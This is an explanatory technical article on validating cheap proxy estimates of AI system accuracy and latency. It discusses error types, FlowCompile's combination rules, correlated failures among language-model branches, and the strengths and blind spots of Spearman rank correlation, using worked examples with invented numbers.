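# Validating a cheap proxy for expensive evaluations with rank correlation, pairwise agreement and bias-corrected error

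## What a cheap proxy replaces and what its validation must show

In AI engineering, a proxy is an estimate that stands in for a measurement requiring much more time or compute. Developers use one when they have too many versions of a system to test each properly. Each version is a configuration, meaning one candidate setting of the system, such as a choice of models, a limit on how much text each model may generate, a hardware layout or a set of training data. The target measurement is the evaluation whose result matters, such as accuracy on a full test set or latency (the time a user waits for an answer). To validate a proxy, developers compare it with the target measurement on a few configurations before they rely on it for the rest.

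Even a workflow of five language-model components has (5 × 4)^5, or 3.2 million, possible configurations when each component can use any of five models and four token budgets (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *FlowCompile*).

One example of a proxy for accuracy comes from testing AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools. Each configuration pairs a model with a scaffold, the program that manages its tools and retries. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one run on 50 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs a median of $163, and that the most expensive run cost $1,600. The target measurement is the share of all 50 tasks that the agent solves, and the proxy is the share it solves of the 21 medium-difficulty tasks, those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Running only those 21 tasks saves about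 $94 per run.

The latency example comes from serving, which means running a finished model for its users. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AIConfigurator*, considered 506 ways of running one large model, Qwen3-235B, on graphics processors (GPUs). Benchmarking all of them takes 99.5 hours. Their tool estimates them in 0.84 seconds by combining stored timings of the small operations that make up a model's work, such as matrix multiplications and transfers between chips. Collecting those timings takes about 30 GPU-hours for each pairing of hardware platform and serving software.

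Five kinds of proxy are common:

- A subset of test items replaces the whole test, as in Ndzomga's case; *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a relative of this method, which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has.
- A smaller model replaces a larger one, and in the experiments of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) the choice of training data mostly had similar effects across a 175-fold difference in computing power, though not always when the small model was very much smaller.
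- Combined component measurements replace a run of the whole system, as in AIConfigurator.
- An analytical hardware model replaces timing with calculation, and *SLIM* (2026), for instance, derives latency largely from formulas for a model's arithmetic and memory traffic.
- Another device replaces the one of interest, which spares developers what Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, put at more than 50 hours of latency measurements per device.

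None of these is an exact simulator, which would reproduce the target measurement itself as well as its ordering. Even detailed simulators fall short of that. Vidur, a widely used one, simulates how individual requests move through a serving system, but *ServeCast* (Incerto, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that its predictions of the time to the first word of an answer were off by 25.0% on average. The paper's own analytical model was off by 11.9%.

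### Choosing with wrong values

Errors of that size may not matter. A developer choosing the fastest of several configurations only needs to know which one is fastest, and a proxy that estimates every latency at twice its true value still identifies it.

In *Using Bad Learners to find Good Configurations*, Nair, Menzies and colleagues (2017) tested how far this holds for ordinary software. They built 21 scenarios from nine open-source systems, including a video encoder, a web server and the database SQLite. They measured every valid configuration in each scenario, except for SQLite, where they measured a sample of the almost four million. Their proxy was a regression tree, a simple model that predicts performance by grouping configurations by their options. On the hardest systems, the error of such predictions reached 80%.

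The team trained the tree by adding one measured configuration at a time. After each addition, they ranked a separate test pool by predicted performance and compared those ranks with the true ones. They stopped training once the ranks had failed to improve three times. They then used the tree to choose the best configuration from a third, unseen pool, and its choice was on average 1.4 places from the true best. Two older methods, which use the accuracy of the predicted values to assess training, came within 0.77 and 0.93 places. The older methods' choices were slightly better, but the ranking method saved measurements, needing about a tenth as many or fewer in eight of the 21 scenarios. In one latency scenario, its median choice was five places off after 33 training measurements, while the older methods used 251 and 576.

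Those counts make the method look slightly better than it is, because they cover only training. The stopping rule also depends on the true ranks of the test pool, so those configurations must be measured too. The pool held a fifth of all configurations, or roughly 570 in that latency scenario. Rank differences are also a crude measure, because the fifth-best configuration may be slightly or much slower than the best. In five scenarios the approach had no advantage, because an accurate model was easy to build anyway.

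*Accuracy Can Lie* (Chen, Gong and Chen, 2025) combined 10 performance models with 17 tuners, programs that search for a good configuration, on 29 systems. In some settings, a more accurate model did not lead to a better configuration in up to 58% of cases, and led to a worse one in up to 24%. This is strong evidence that low average error is a poor test of a proxy used to choose between options. It is weaker evidence for any particular alternative test, because the outcome also depends on where the tuner searches. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two models of the data-processing system Hadoop gave performance surfaces that looked almost identical when plotted, but the same tuner got rather different results on them.

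### Five parts of a proxy's error

Whether an error can spoil a choice depends on its form. Write *t(c)* for the target measurement of configuration *c* and *p(c)* for the proxy's estimate. Then

*p(c) = g(a · t(c) + b) + u(c) + e(c)*

Here *b* is a constant offset, such as a fixed network delay that a latency estimate omits for every configuration. The factor *a* is a scale error, as when a proxy device takes twice as long for everything. The function *g* is a monotone distortion, which always rises but stretches some differences and squeezes others, as an easy test does when all the strong configurations score close to 100%. The term *u(c)* is an error specific to a configuration or family of configurations, and it recurs in every run. For instance, a hardware model that omits traffic between chips will underestimate the latency of every configuration that spreads over many chips. The remaining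 term, *e(c)*, is random noise, which differs from run to run.

Four invented configurations show the effects. A and C use one family of models, B and D another.

| Accuracy (%) | A | B | C | D | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target measurement | 60 | 66 | 70 | 74 | D, C, B, A |
| Constant offset (+5) | 65 | 71 | 75 | 79 | D, C, B, A |
| Wrong scale (halved) | 30 | 33 | 35 | 37 | D, C, B, A |
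| Monotone distortion (squared, divided by 100) | 36.0 | 43.6 | 49.0 | 54.8 | D, C, B, A |
| Family error (+7 for A and C) | 67 | 66 | 77 | 74 | C, D, A, B |
| Random noise (+2, −1, +3, −2) | 62 | 65 | 73 | 72 | C, D, B, A |

Offset, scale and monotone distortion cannot change the order, provided that *a* is positive and *g* rises everywhere. If *t(D)* is larger than *t(C)*, it stays larger when both are multiplied by a positive number, shifted by a constant or passed through a rising function. Laboratory chemists know that correlation can hide such errors. Sotgia, Mangoni and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies to enhance graphic and results interpretation of a regression-based approach*, give the example of an assay that reads exactly double the reference value in every sample and still correlates with it perfectly. The assay fails a chemist who needs the concentration, but its error is harmless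 to someone who only wants to know which sample has the most.

The family error and the noise can change the order. In the table, each makes the developer choose C instead of D, which loses four points of accuracy. Two configurations swap places when the difference between their *u* and *e* terms outweighs the gap that *g* leaves between them. A distortion that does no harm alone can therefore do harm when combined with family error or noise. For example, halving the scale shrinks the gap between C and D from four points to two, so noise of the same size reverses them more often. At the extreme, *g* is flat and the gap disappears. When Ndzomga selected only the hardest tasks, which nearly every agent fails, the agents' scores hardly differed, and the ranking was much worse than with tasks of middling difficulty.

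Repeating measurements averages out noise but does not reduce the family error *u(c)*. With noise, repetition corrects the order sooner than the values. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) explains that with *n* repeated measurements, the error of an average shrinks only like 1/√*n*, while the probability of picking the wrong winner falls exponentially. The field of ordinal optimization is based on this difference, and the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science's *Ordinal Optimization* (2013) traces it to work by Ho and colleagues in 1992. With the family error in the table, however, a thousand repetitions would put C first every time. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports a real case from training-data experiments, in which small changes to the learning rate, the step size in training, were enough to change which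 dataset looked best on a small model, so a developer who uses only one learning rate may never notice the error.

Ndzomga's account of agent benchmarks uses a simpler version of this split, with a scale, a level shift and a residual. Only a large enough residual can reverse the order of a pair. The data fit this account. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions for scaffolds not used to select the tasks explained only 65% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.65) but ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly, so most of the error was evidently of a kind that doesn't change the order.

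A proxy's average error does not show how closely its estimates follow the real values. Xu and colleagues report that AIConfigurator's estimates of the time to first token (roughly, the first word of the answer) were off by an average of 22.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 18.3% for a 235-billion-parameter one. The estimates for the larger model had the lower error but followed the real latencies less closely, with a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.89 for the smaller model.

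### Three uses of a proxy

How much of the error a developer can tolerate depends on what the estimates are for.

Picking one winner is the least demanding use of a proxy. The proxy has to rank the best configuration, or one nearly as good, first, but the order of the bottom half of the list doesn't matter. Any offset, positive scale or monotone distortion is acceptable.

Often, though, a developer wants to keep several configurations, because some users need speed and others need accuracy. The developer can then keep the frontier, which is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on accuracy or latency without being worse on the other. Correct order is enough here too, as Lu and colleagues proved for neural networks on two devices. Suppose all networks have the same latency order on both devices. The networks that meet a given latency limit on the first device are the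 fastest ones there, and they are also the fastest on the second device, so some limit on the second device admits exactly the same networks. The most accurate network in that group is therefore the same on both devices. Because this holds for every limit, both devices have the same frontier.

In that proof, the accuracies are given and only latency is estimated by a proxy. When both are estimated, both sets of estimates have to rank the configurations correctly, and a small error can remove a good configuration from the frontier. Suppose one configuration reaches 80% accuracy in 10 seconds and another reaches 79% in 9.5 seconds. Both belong on the frontier, but if the latency estimates reverse their order, the second appears both slower and less accurate and is dropped.

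Choosing a point on the frontier can depend on the proxy's scale as well as its ordering. Suppose a developer will give up half a percentage point of accuracy to save a second, and is comparing a configuration that reaches 80% in 10 seconds with one that reaches 84% in 20. Deducting half a point per second gives scores of 75 and 74, so the developer should choose the faster configuration. With a proxy that halves all latencies, the scores become 77.5 and 79, and the developer would choose the slower one, even though the proxy orders the two correctly on both accuracy and latency.

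A proxy must be most accurate when it is used to check configurations against an absolute limit. *SLIM*, for example, is used to find the setting with the highest throughput (work done per second) that meets a latency target. The proxy must estimate values correctly near the limit, to tell which configurations pass, and must order the passing ones correctly, to find the best. A constant offset, harmless in the earlier uses, is a serious problem here. If a latency estimate omits two seconds everywhere, a configuration estimated at 9.5 seconds will exceed a ten-second limit. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the reduced task set for claims about absolute capability.

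In one of Xu and colleagues' case studies, an estimate alone could not have settled whether the selected configuration met the latency limit. The limit was 1,200 milliseconds to the first token, and the configuration is listed at 1,069, about 11% below it. In their separate accuracy tests, on other hardware and a simpler serving layout, the tool's estimates of time to first token were off by 17% to 22% on average, depending on the model and the serving software. Those averages exclude every case above 1,000 milliseconds, the range that contains this limit.

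A proxy that only ranks configurations correctly is still useful under a limit, because the ranking helps a developer choose which ones to measure. Lu and colleagues prove that a matching limit exists on the proxy device, but their proof does not give its value. A developer can find it by calibration, which uses a few real measurements to convert estimates into realistic values, or by searching directly. With 64 frontier configurations in the correct order of latency, the developer can measure the middle one on the target device, discard the half that it rules out, and repeat. This finds the slowest configuration within the budget after at most seven measurements.

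## How component measurements are combined into an estimate

Li and colleagues built FlowCompile to choose settings for workflows (fixed programs made of several language-model calls). The tool measures each component separately and combines the results with a formula, instead of running the whole workflow in every configuration.

For example, in their workflow for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, up to three calls each write a program, and another call picks or merges the candidates. Ordinary code then runs the result against public tests, and if the program fails, a repair call tries to fix it. A configuration specifies which optional calls run, which of five Qwen-3 models makes each call, and how many tokens (word fragments) the model may use for reasoning. The other workflows answer school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and questions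 that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA).

### Recording and profiling the components

A benchmark supplies the correct final answer to each problem but no correct outputs for the intermediate calls. FlowCompile gets these by running the workflow with a stronger model, GPT-5, on a fifth of the benchmark's problems and recording the input and output of every call. A language model judge then filters the records. It is given the problem, the correct answer and the full trace, and keeps a call only if it was done well and helped to produce a correct final answer. The remaining records form a small test for each component, with GPT-5's outputs as the reference answers.

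Each component is then tested separately, once for every combination of model and token budget. It receives the recorded input, so no other component has to run. Code scores the outputs where possible, by matching final answers in mathematics, measuring word overlap on HotpotQA and running the public tests on programs. A model judge scores outputs that code can't check, such as those of the component that merges candidate answers. The resulting profile gives an accuracy *p* and a latency *ℓ* for each setting of each component.

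### The combination rules

Four rules turn the component accuracies into an estimate for the workflow.

| Arrangement | Estimated accuracy | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential steps | *p₁ × p₂ × …* | Every step succeeds |
| All-branch | *p₁ × p₂ × …* | Every parallel branch succeeds |
| Either-branch | *1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …* | At least one parallel branch succeeds |
| Conditional | *p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂* | The first step succeeds, or it fails and the second succeeds |

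None of the four benchmark workflows needs the all-branch rule.

For latency, Li and colleagues assume a single device that runs one call at a time, so they add the latencies of all calls, even those in parallel branches. They weight the latency of a conditional step by the probability that it runs, which gives an expected latency of *ℓ₁ + (1 − p₁)ℓ₂*. On hardware that runs branches simultaneously, a developer could use the latency of the slowest path instead of the sum and keep the same profiles.

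Take an invented coding workflow with two copies of a programmer, a selector that picks one of their programs, and one repair attempt.

| Component | Accuracy | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer (each copy) | 0.60 | 10 s |
| Selector | 0.90 | 4 s |
| Repair | 0.50 | 12 s |

The estimate takes four steps:

1. At least one program is correct with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.
2. The selector follows in sequence, so the accuracy before repair is 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.756.
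3. Repair runs in the remaining 24.4% of cases and succeeds in half of them, which raises the accuracy to 0.756 + 0.244 × 0.50 = 0.878.
4. The expected latency is 10 + 10 + 4 + 0.244 × 12 = 26.9 seconds.

### What the shortcut saves

Testing all of the roughly 1.04 million configurations on HotpotQA, at about 10 minutes each, would take about 173,333 hours, or almost 20 years. Profiling took about one hour on 32 H100 GPUs. Even counted as 32 GPU-hours, this is less than 1/5,000 of the time needed to test every configuration.

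| Benchmark | Possible configurations | Profiled component settings |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.37 billion | 325 |
| MATH-500 | 4.84 billion | 375 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.56 million | 225 |
| HotpotQA | 1.04 million | 240 |

The numbers differ so much because the number of configurations multiplies across components, while the number of profiling runs only adds. The comparison favors FlowCompile, though, because no developer would test a million configurations. A more realistic alternative is to test a few hundred whole workflows and predict the results for the rest.

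FlowCompile also discards any setting that is not on its component's own frontier of accuracy and latency. Under the rules above, a better component never makes the estimate for the workflow worse, so this step removes nothing from the estimated frontier. It leaves 4,017 configurations on HotpotQA, and combining their profiles takes a hundredth of a second. However, the step can remove settings that belong on the real frontier, because a good setting may do badly on the component's small test by chance, or do better inside the workflow than on GPT-5's inputs.

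### Components that fail on the same questions

The either-branch rule multiplies failure rates, which is correct only when the branches fail independently. In general, for two branches,

*P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov*

where Cov is the covariance of the two failures, a number that is positive when they coincide more often than chance would have it. The rule therefore overestimates the chance of at least one success by exactly this covariance. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, also prove the mirror image: when two components must both succeed, multiplying their success rates underestimates the result by the same amount.

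Branches can fail together without influencing each other, because some questions are harder than others. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, its accuracy is 50%. The either-branch rule then predicts that at least one of three attempts will succeed on 87.5% of questions, but the true figure is still 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for repeated attempts by one model, the rule gives an upper limit, and that the true figure is lower whenever questions differ in difficulty. The paper reports correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same question in logs of Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, the smaller model solved 77% of questions per attempt, with a correlation of 0.47. These figures imply that at least one of two attempts succeeds on about 86% of questions, while the either-branch rule gives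 95%.

FlowCompile appears to use the rule in this situation. The HotpotQA workflow has up to three answer generators, and each component has 80 possible settings. The total of 1.04 million configurations matches all active generators sharing one setting and is too small for each to have its own. If they do share one, the parallel branches are copies of one model with one token budget.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how strongly such copies fail together. They gave 6,000 retail and finance tasks to two agents running the same model and scored the results with code. The agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The second agent worked from the first one's output, so it may have inherited some of its failures. But the overlap was also large in a separate test with parallel branches that never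 saw each other's work, so inheritance can't be the whole explanation. Using another vendor's model for the second agent helped only a little. Both agents still failed on 33% of tasks, compared with the 14% expected under independence.

If both programmers in the invented workflow fail on the same problem 36% of the time instead of the assumed 16%, accuracy after repair falls from 87.8% to 78.8%. Expected latency rises from 26.9 to 29.1 seconds because repair runs more often. A configuration with one stronger programmer, which is right 75% of the time and takes 20 seconds, needs no selector and reaches 87.5% in 23 seconds with the same repair step. The two-programmer version is therefore slower and almost nine points less accurate, but the estimates place both configurations on the frontier because they show the two-programmer version as slower and slightly more accurate. This is the family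 error *u(c)* from the previous section, which here favors configurations with many branches.

Mixing models within one family may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. FlowCompile's experiments use only Qwen-3 models. A component that merges candidate answers can also choose a wrong answer because several candidates agree on it.

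With many branches, correcting the rule for the measured correlation between each pair of models can still underestimate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on MATH-500 and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. This is about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 17 failures, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

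A correct candidate also has to be chosen. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, the smaller Llama-3 model answered every GSM8K question correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts, but its most common answer was right on only 87% of questions. FlowCompile accounts for this step by profiling the merging component, but it uses GPT-5's candidates. These are probably correct more often than a small model's, so the choice is easier than it will be in use.

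How much this optimism distorts FlowCompile's choices depends on the benchmark. On HotpotQA, every configuration it selected has two active components, so the rule did not lead it to add branches. On the two mathematics benchmarks, most configurations selected for high accuracy have four active components. The extra branches may improve accuracy there, but an optimistic rule would produce the same pattern even if they didn't. On MATH-500, the accuracy estimates were also least reliable for ranking configurations.

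### Inputs from a stronger model

Multiplying the accuracies of two sequential steps gives the exact accuracy of the workflow if a wrong output from the first step always leads to a wrong final answer, and if the second step's accuracy is measured on the first step's correct outputs in the same configuration. FlowCompile instead measures the second step on GPT-5's correct outputs. A small model's correct output may be harder to use, for instance because it is badly organised or leaves out a useful detail. The estimate is then too high, especially for configurations that put a weak model early in the workflow.

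In *DAGGER*, Liakopoulos and Yadwadkar (2026) connected pairs of small models in two-step workflows on three question-answering datasets. They divided the second model's accuracy on the first model's real output by its accuracy on correct input, and the ratios ranged from about 0.39 to 0.92. Variation this large can change the order of configurations. The ratios overstate the problem for FlowCompile, though, because some of the first model's outputs were wrong, and the product rule already counts those errors through the first step's accuracy.

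Shared difficulty works in the opposite direction. Questions that the first step gets right tend to be easy, so the second step does better on them than it does on average. In the two-agent experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, both agents succeeded on 60% of tasks, whereas the product of their success rates is 38%. Part of this difference is because they measured the second agent inside the running workflow, so its success rate already includes the harm done by bad inputs. Multiplying it by the first agent's success rate counts that harm twice.

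*Planner-as-Router* (2026) reports errors in the other direction, with the product of the component accuracies exceeding the measured accuracy. With one way of assigning models to steps, the product was 77.5% and the measured accuracy 25.0%; with another, they were 43.1% and 27.8%. This was a small pilot with a confound that the paper acknowledges, so it is weak evidence of how large the error usually is. But it does show that a developer can't safely treat the product as a lower limit on accuracy.

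In *Atlas*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) provide the most direct evidence on ordering. For three workflows that retrieve documents and answer questions from them, they ranked configurations by the product of standalone component accuracies and compared this with the ranking by measured accuracy. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.295 for the simplest workflow, 0.186 after they added a component that chooses between a small and a large model, and 0.068 after they added a revision loop. None of the five configurations with the highest products was among the five with the highest measured accuracy. When they instead measured each pair of neighbouring components together, the agreement rose to between 0.78 and 0.95 across four workflows.

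That is a serious warning about the product rule, but it does not test FlowCompile, which builds its profiles from records of the workflow itself and has separate rules for branches and repairs. To check whether the choice of reference model matters, Li and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA procedure with GPT-5-mini and the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B in place of GPT-5. The selected configurations performed about equally well. This is reassuring for HotpotQA, where the selected workflows pass work from one component to another only once. In longer workflows, errors from the choice of reference model have more chances to build up, and the paper lists inputs from different upstream configurations as a limitation.

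The judge's filter adds another bias. It drops problems that GPT-5's workflow got wrong, so the component tests are probably easier than the benchmark as a whole. This raises the estimates for all configurations and hides differences that appear only on the hardest problems.

### Repairs and missing time

The conditional rule is equivalent to the either-branch rule, because *p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂* equals *1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*. It is optimistic for the same reason, which is that the programs that reach the repair step come from problems on which one attempt has already failed. The repair component is tested on failures that GPT-5 encountered and then fixed, which may be very different from a small model's failures. The rule also gives every wrong program a chance of repair, but the workflow starts repair only when a public test fails, so a wrong program that passes the public tests skips repair.

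Latency is easier to combine. Gravara and colleagues, for example, add 12 milliseconds for retrieving documents, 38 for reordering them and 385 for writing the answer, to get about 435. Such a sum is too low if it omits a step, and FlowCompile leaves out the time spent running tests on generated programs. Li and colleagues explain that this step is deterministic and involves no language model, but it still adds to the user's wait.

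Studies of coding agents suggest how much time the estimates could be leaving out. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that running tools took on average 19.8% of active time with one model and 34.9% with another, and that tests were the largest part of the time spent on shell commands. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), running commands and code took 38% of total latency on one programming benchmark and 25% on another. These agents use tools more freely than FlowCompile's fixed workflow, which runs only the public tests of short programming problems, so FlowCompile's missing share is probably smaller. But each repair attempt can bring another round of tests, so the estimates understate latency more for configurations that repair often. Comparing the estimates with the paper's measured latencies would not reveal this bias, because those measurements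 also include only the models' running time.

### The two requirements

Li and colleagues accept that the estimates will be wrong in absolute terms. They state two weaker requirements, which they present as assumptions:

- **Frontier consistency:** configurations on the real frontier are likely to be on the estimated one too, and configurations that are clearly worse than others are unlikely to appear there.
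- **Local order preservation:** near the frontier, if one configuration really performs at least as well as another, the estimates put them in the same order with high probability.

The combination rules do not guarantee either requirement. Whether they hold depends on how the errors described above vary between configurations, and determining that requires measuring whole workflows. The paper gives no numbers for "likely" or "high probability", so it does not define how many mistakes would count as a failure.

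The second requirement is also limited, because Li and colleagues state it for accuracy and latency together. It applies to a pair of configurations only when one is at least as good as the other on both. It therefore doesn't apply to two different points on the frontier, where one is always faster and the other more accurate. To find the most accurate configuration within a latency limit, a developer needs to rank configurations correctly on accuracy and on latency separately. Li and colleagues compared these separate rankings with real measurements, using 20 configurations from each benchmark.

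## Spearman correlation between estimated and measured values

To compare those rankings, Li and colleagues report the Spearman correlation, written ρ (rho), which measures how closely two orderings of the same configurations agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

### Calculating ρ

A developer ranks the configurations once by the proxy's estimates and once by the measurements, then calculates the ordinary correlation, known as the Pearson correlation, between the two sets of ranks. If *rᵢ* is the rank of configuration *i* by estimate, *sᵢ* is its rank by measurement, and *r̄* and *s̄* are the average ranks, then

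*ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)*

Without ties, both sets of ranks are simply the numbers from 1 to *N*, the number of configurations. Both sums under the root then equal *N(N² − 1)/12*, and the formula reduces to a shortcut that needs only the rank differences *dᵢ = rᵢ − sᵢ*:

*ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))*

*Signal and Noise* (2025) gives this shortcut as one way to check whether small language models rank training datasets in the same order as large ones.

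Six invented configurations, which later sections use again, show the calculation. The values are latencies in seconds, and rank 1 is the fastest.

| Configuration | Estimate | Measurement | Rank by estimate | Rank by measurement | *d²* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| L3 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| L4 | 13 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| L5 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
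| L6 | 30 | 48 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The proxy swaps L2 and L3 and ranks the rest correctly. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. The general formula gives the same value, 16.5/17.5.

The shortcut formula can also be solved for the average squared rank difference, *(1 − ρ)(N² − 1)/6*, which helps in interpreting a published ρ. Li and colleagues report a ρ for latency of 0.98 on GSM8K, 0.97 on MATH-500, 0.99 on HotpotQA and 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, and a ρ for accuracy of 0.93 on GSM8K and 0.81 on MATH-500. With 20 configurations and no ties, a ρ of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.8 places, and a ρ of 0.81 to 3.6 places. So on MATH-500, a configuration that the proxy ranks fifth for accuracy could easily rank second or ninth when measured.

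### Ties

Ties are common when the target measurement is accuracy, because a test of 50 tasks has only 51 possible scores. Tied configurations usually get the average of the places they occupy. If the proxy had estimated 6 seconds for both L2 and L3, they would share places 2 and 3, and each would get rank 2.5. The general formula then gives a ρ of 0.986, so a proxy that can't separate L2 from L3 gets a higher ρ than one that puts them in the wrong order.

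The shortcut is not exact when there are ties. Suppose a coarse proxy only labels L1, L2 and L3 "fast" and the others "slow". The ranks by estimate are 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, and the correct ρ is 0.878, but the shortcut gives 0.886. Both values look high, even though the proxy doesn't help in choosing among the three fastest configurations.

If the proxy gives every configuration the same value, ρ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Strength Is Not Value* (2026), a study of measures for finding errors in data tables, leaves such cases out of its averages rather than counting them as zero. This is mathematically sound, but readers should know how many cases were left out, since a proxy that often gives every configuration the same value could still have a high average on the remaining cases.

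### How ρ differs from Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation on the original values measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For the six configurations it is 0.988, slightly higher than ρ, because the swapped pair differs by only two seconds and the slow configurations lie close to a line.

Applying a strictly increasing function to the estimates leaves ρ unchanged because it preserves their order. Cubing the six estimates lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.950 but leaves ρ at 0.943. Replacing each estimate *x* with 2 to the power *x* lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.845 and still leaves ρ at 0.943, even though the estimate for L6 becomes about 34 years. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses ρ to compare orderings and Pearson correlation for checks where the scale matters.

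Errors that keep the configurations in the same order, such as a constant offset, can't lower ρ. This makes ρ suitable for testing a proxy used to choose between configurations, but it also means that ρ can't show whether a configuration meets a latency limit.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict how accurate an image classifier will be on unfamiliar kinds of images. It compares ρ with R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, and shows three cases where they differ. In one, R² was fairly high and ρ low because a few classifiers with very poor accuracy largely determined the line. In another, the predictions ran in the wrong direction, but R² was still very high because it is the same whether the line rises or falls. In the third, the relation was curved but mostly rising, so R² was fairly low and ρ high.

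*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to estimating people's ratings of words with language models, recommends calculating both Pearson correlation and Spearman's ρ. Pearson correlation depends more on the extreme values, while ρ depends more on differences among the many values in the middle, and those differences may be tiny. If Pearson correlation is clearly higher, the agreement comes largely from the extremes. In that case, a developer's proxy may separate very good configurations from very bad ones but rank the ones in between poorly.

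### Mistakes that ρ does not distinguish

Swapping two adjacent items in the ranking lowers ρ by the same amount wherever they are. Swapping L1 and L2, or L5 and L6, would give the same 0.943 as swapping L2 and L3. But only swapping L1 and L2 would make a developer who wants the fastest configuration choose the wrong one, so the top of the ranking needs a separate check.

The difference in running time between swapped configurations does not affect ρ either. If L2 took 21 seconds instead of 13, it would still rank third and ρ would still be 0.943, but a developer who chose L2 over L3 would lose ten seconds instead of two. ρ depends on how many places each configuration moves between the two rankings. The formula squares that number, so one large displacement can lower ρ more than several small ones. Among six configurations, three separate swaps of neighbours give a ρ of 0.829, while moving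 the fastest configuration to last place and keeping the rest in order gives 0.143.

In one comparison of robot simulators, the simulator with the higher ρ made more serious ranking mistakes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares how simulators rank five robot-control models with how the models rank on real robots. When the tests varied lighting and image quality, ρ was 0.7 for the simulator SIMPLER and 0.6 for the simulator REALM. The paper also calculates a penalty that grows with the real performance gap between wrongly ordered models, which was 0.102 for SIMPLER and 0.046 for REALM. With only five models, swapping two neighbours changes ρ by 0.1, so the difference in ρ is too small to mean much. The difference in the penalty is larger, but it is also based on few real trials.

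### The range of configurations

The same proxy can have a high or low ρ depending on how much the configurations differ. In the table below, the proxy makes the same six errors in both sets of configurations: +5, 0, +3, −3, +2 and −4 seconds.

| Set | Measurements | Estimates | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar configurations | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 15, 12, 17, 13, 20, 16 | 0.486 |
| Widely spread configurations | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 15, 20, 33, 37, 52, 56 | 1 |

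In the second set, the gaps between values are so large that none of the errors change the ranking. A developer who validates a proxy on a wide range of values and then uses it to choose between close competitors will therefore expect it to rank them more accurately than it does.

Adding poor configurations has a similar effect. Among L1, L2 and L3 alone, the one swap gives a ρ of 0.5. Among all six configurations ρ is 0.943, and adding four even slower ones in the correct order raises it to 0.988. The proxy orders L2 and L3 no better in the last case than in the first.

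Wide gaps in quality between the items being ranked can inflate a proxy's rank correlation. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied ROUGE, an automatic score that counts word sequences shared between a computer's summary and a human's. Researchers had validated ROUGE on programs that fell into clusters of low, medium and high quality, about five ROUGE points apart, but the improvements reported in recent papers averaged only half a point. For pairs of programs that close together, Kendall's τ between ROUGE and human judgments was near zero. Kendall's τ is based on the number of correctly ordered pairs, but wide gaps inflate Spearman's ρ for the same reason.

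Tests of language models show the same pattern. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined small subsets of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, using models with 8 billion parameters. The subsets agreed least with the full benchmark about models in the middle of the range, where many have similar accuracy. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes in companies. Its ranking of 12 models correlated with their ranking on real changes at ρ = 0.92. The model Sonnet shifted most, from second on the benchmark to fifth on real changes, which by the shortcut formula accounts for roughly 40% of the total squared rank difference. That shift may mean little, because the models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes had very close scores. The correlation is also fragile, since leaving out two of the real changes, both at US banks,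 lowers it to 0.73.

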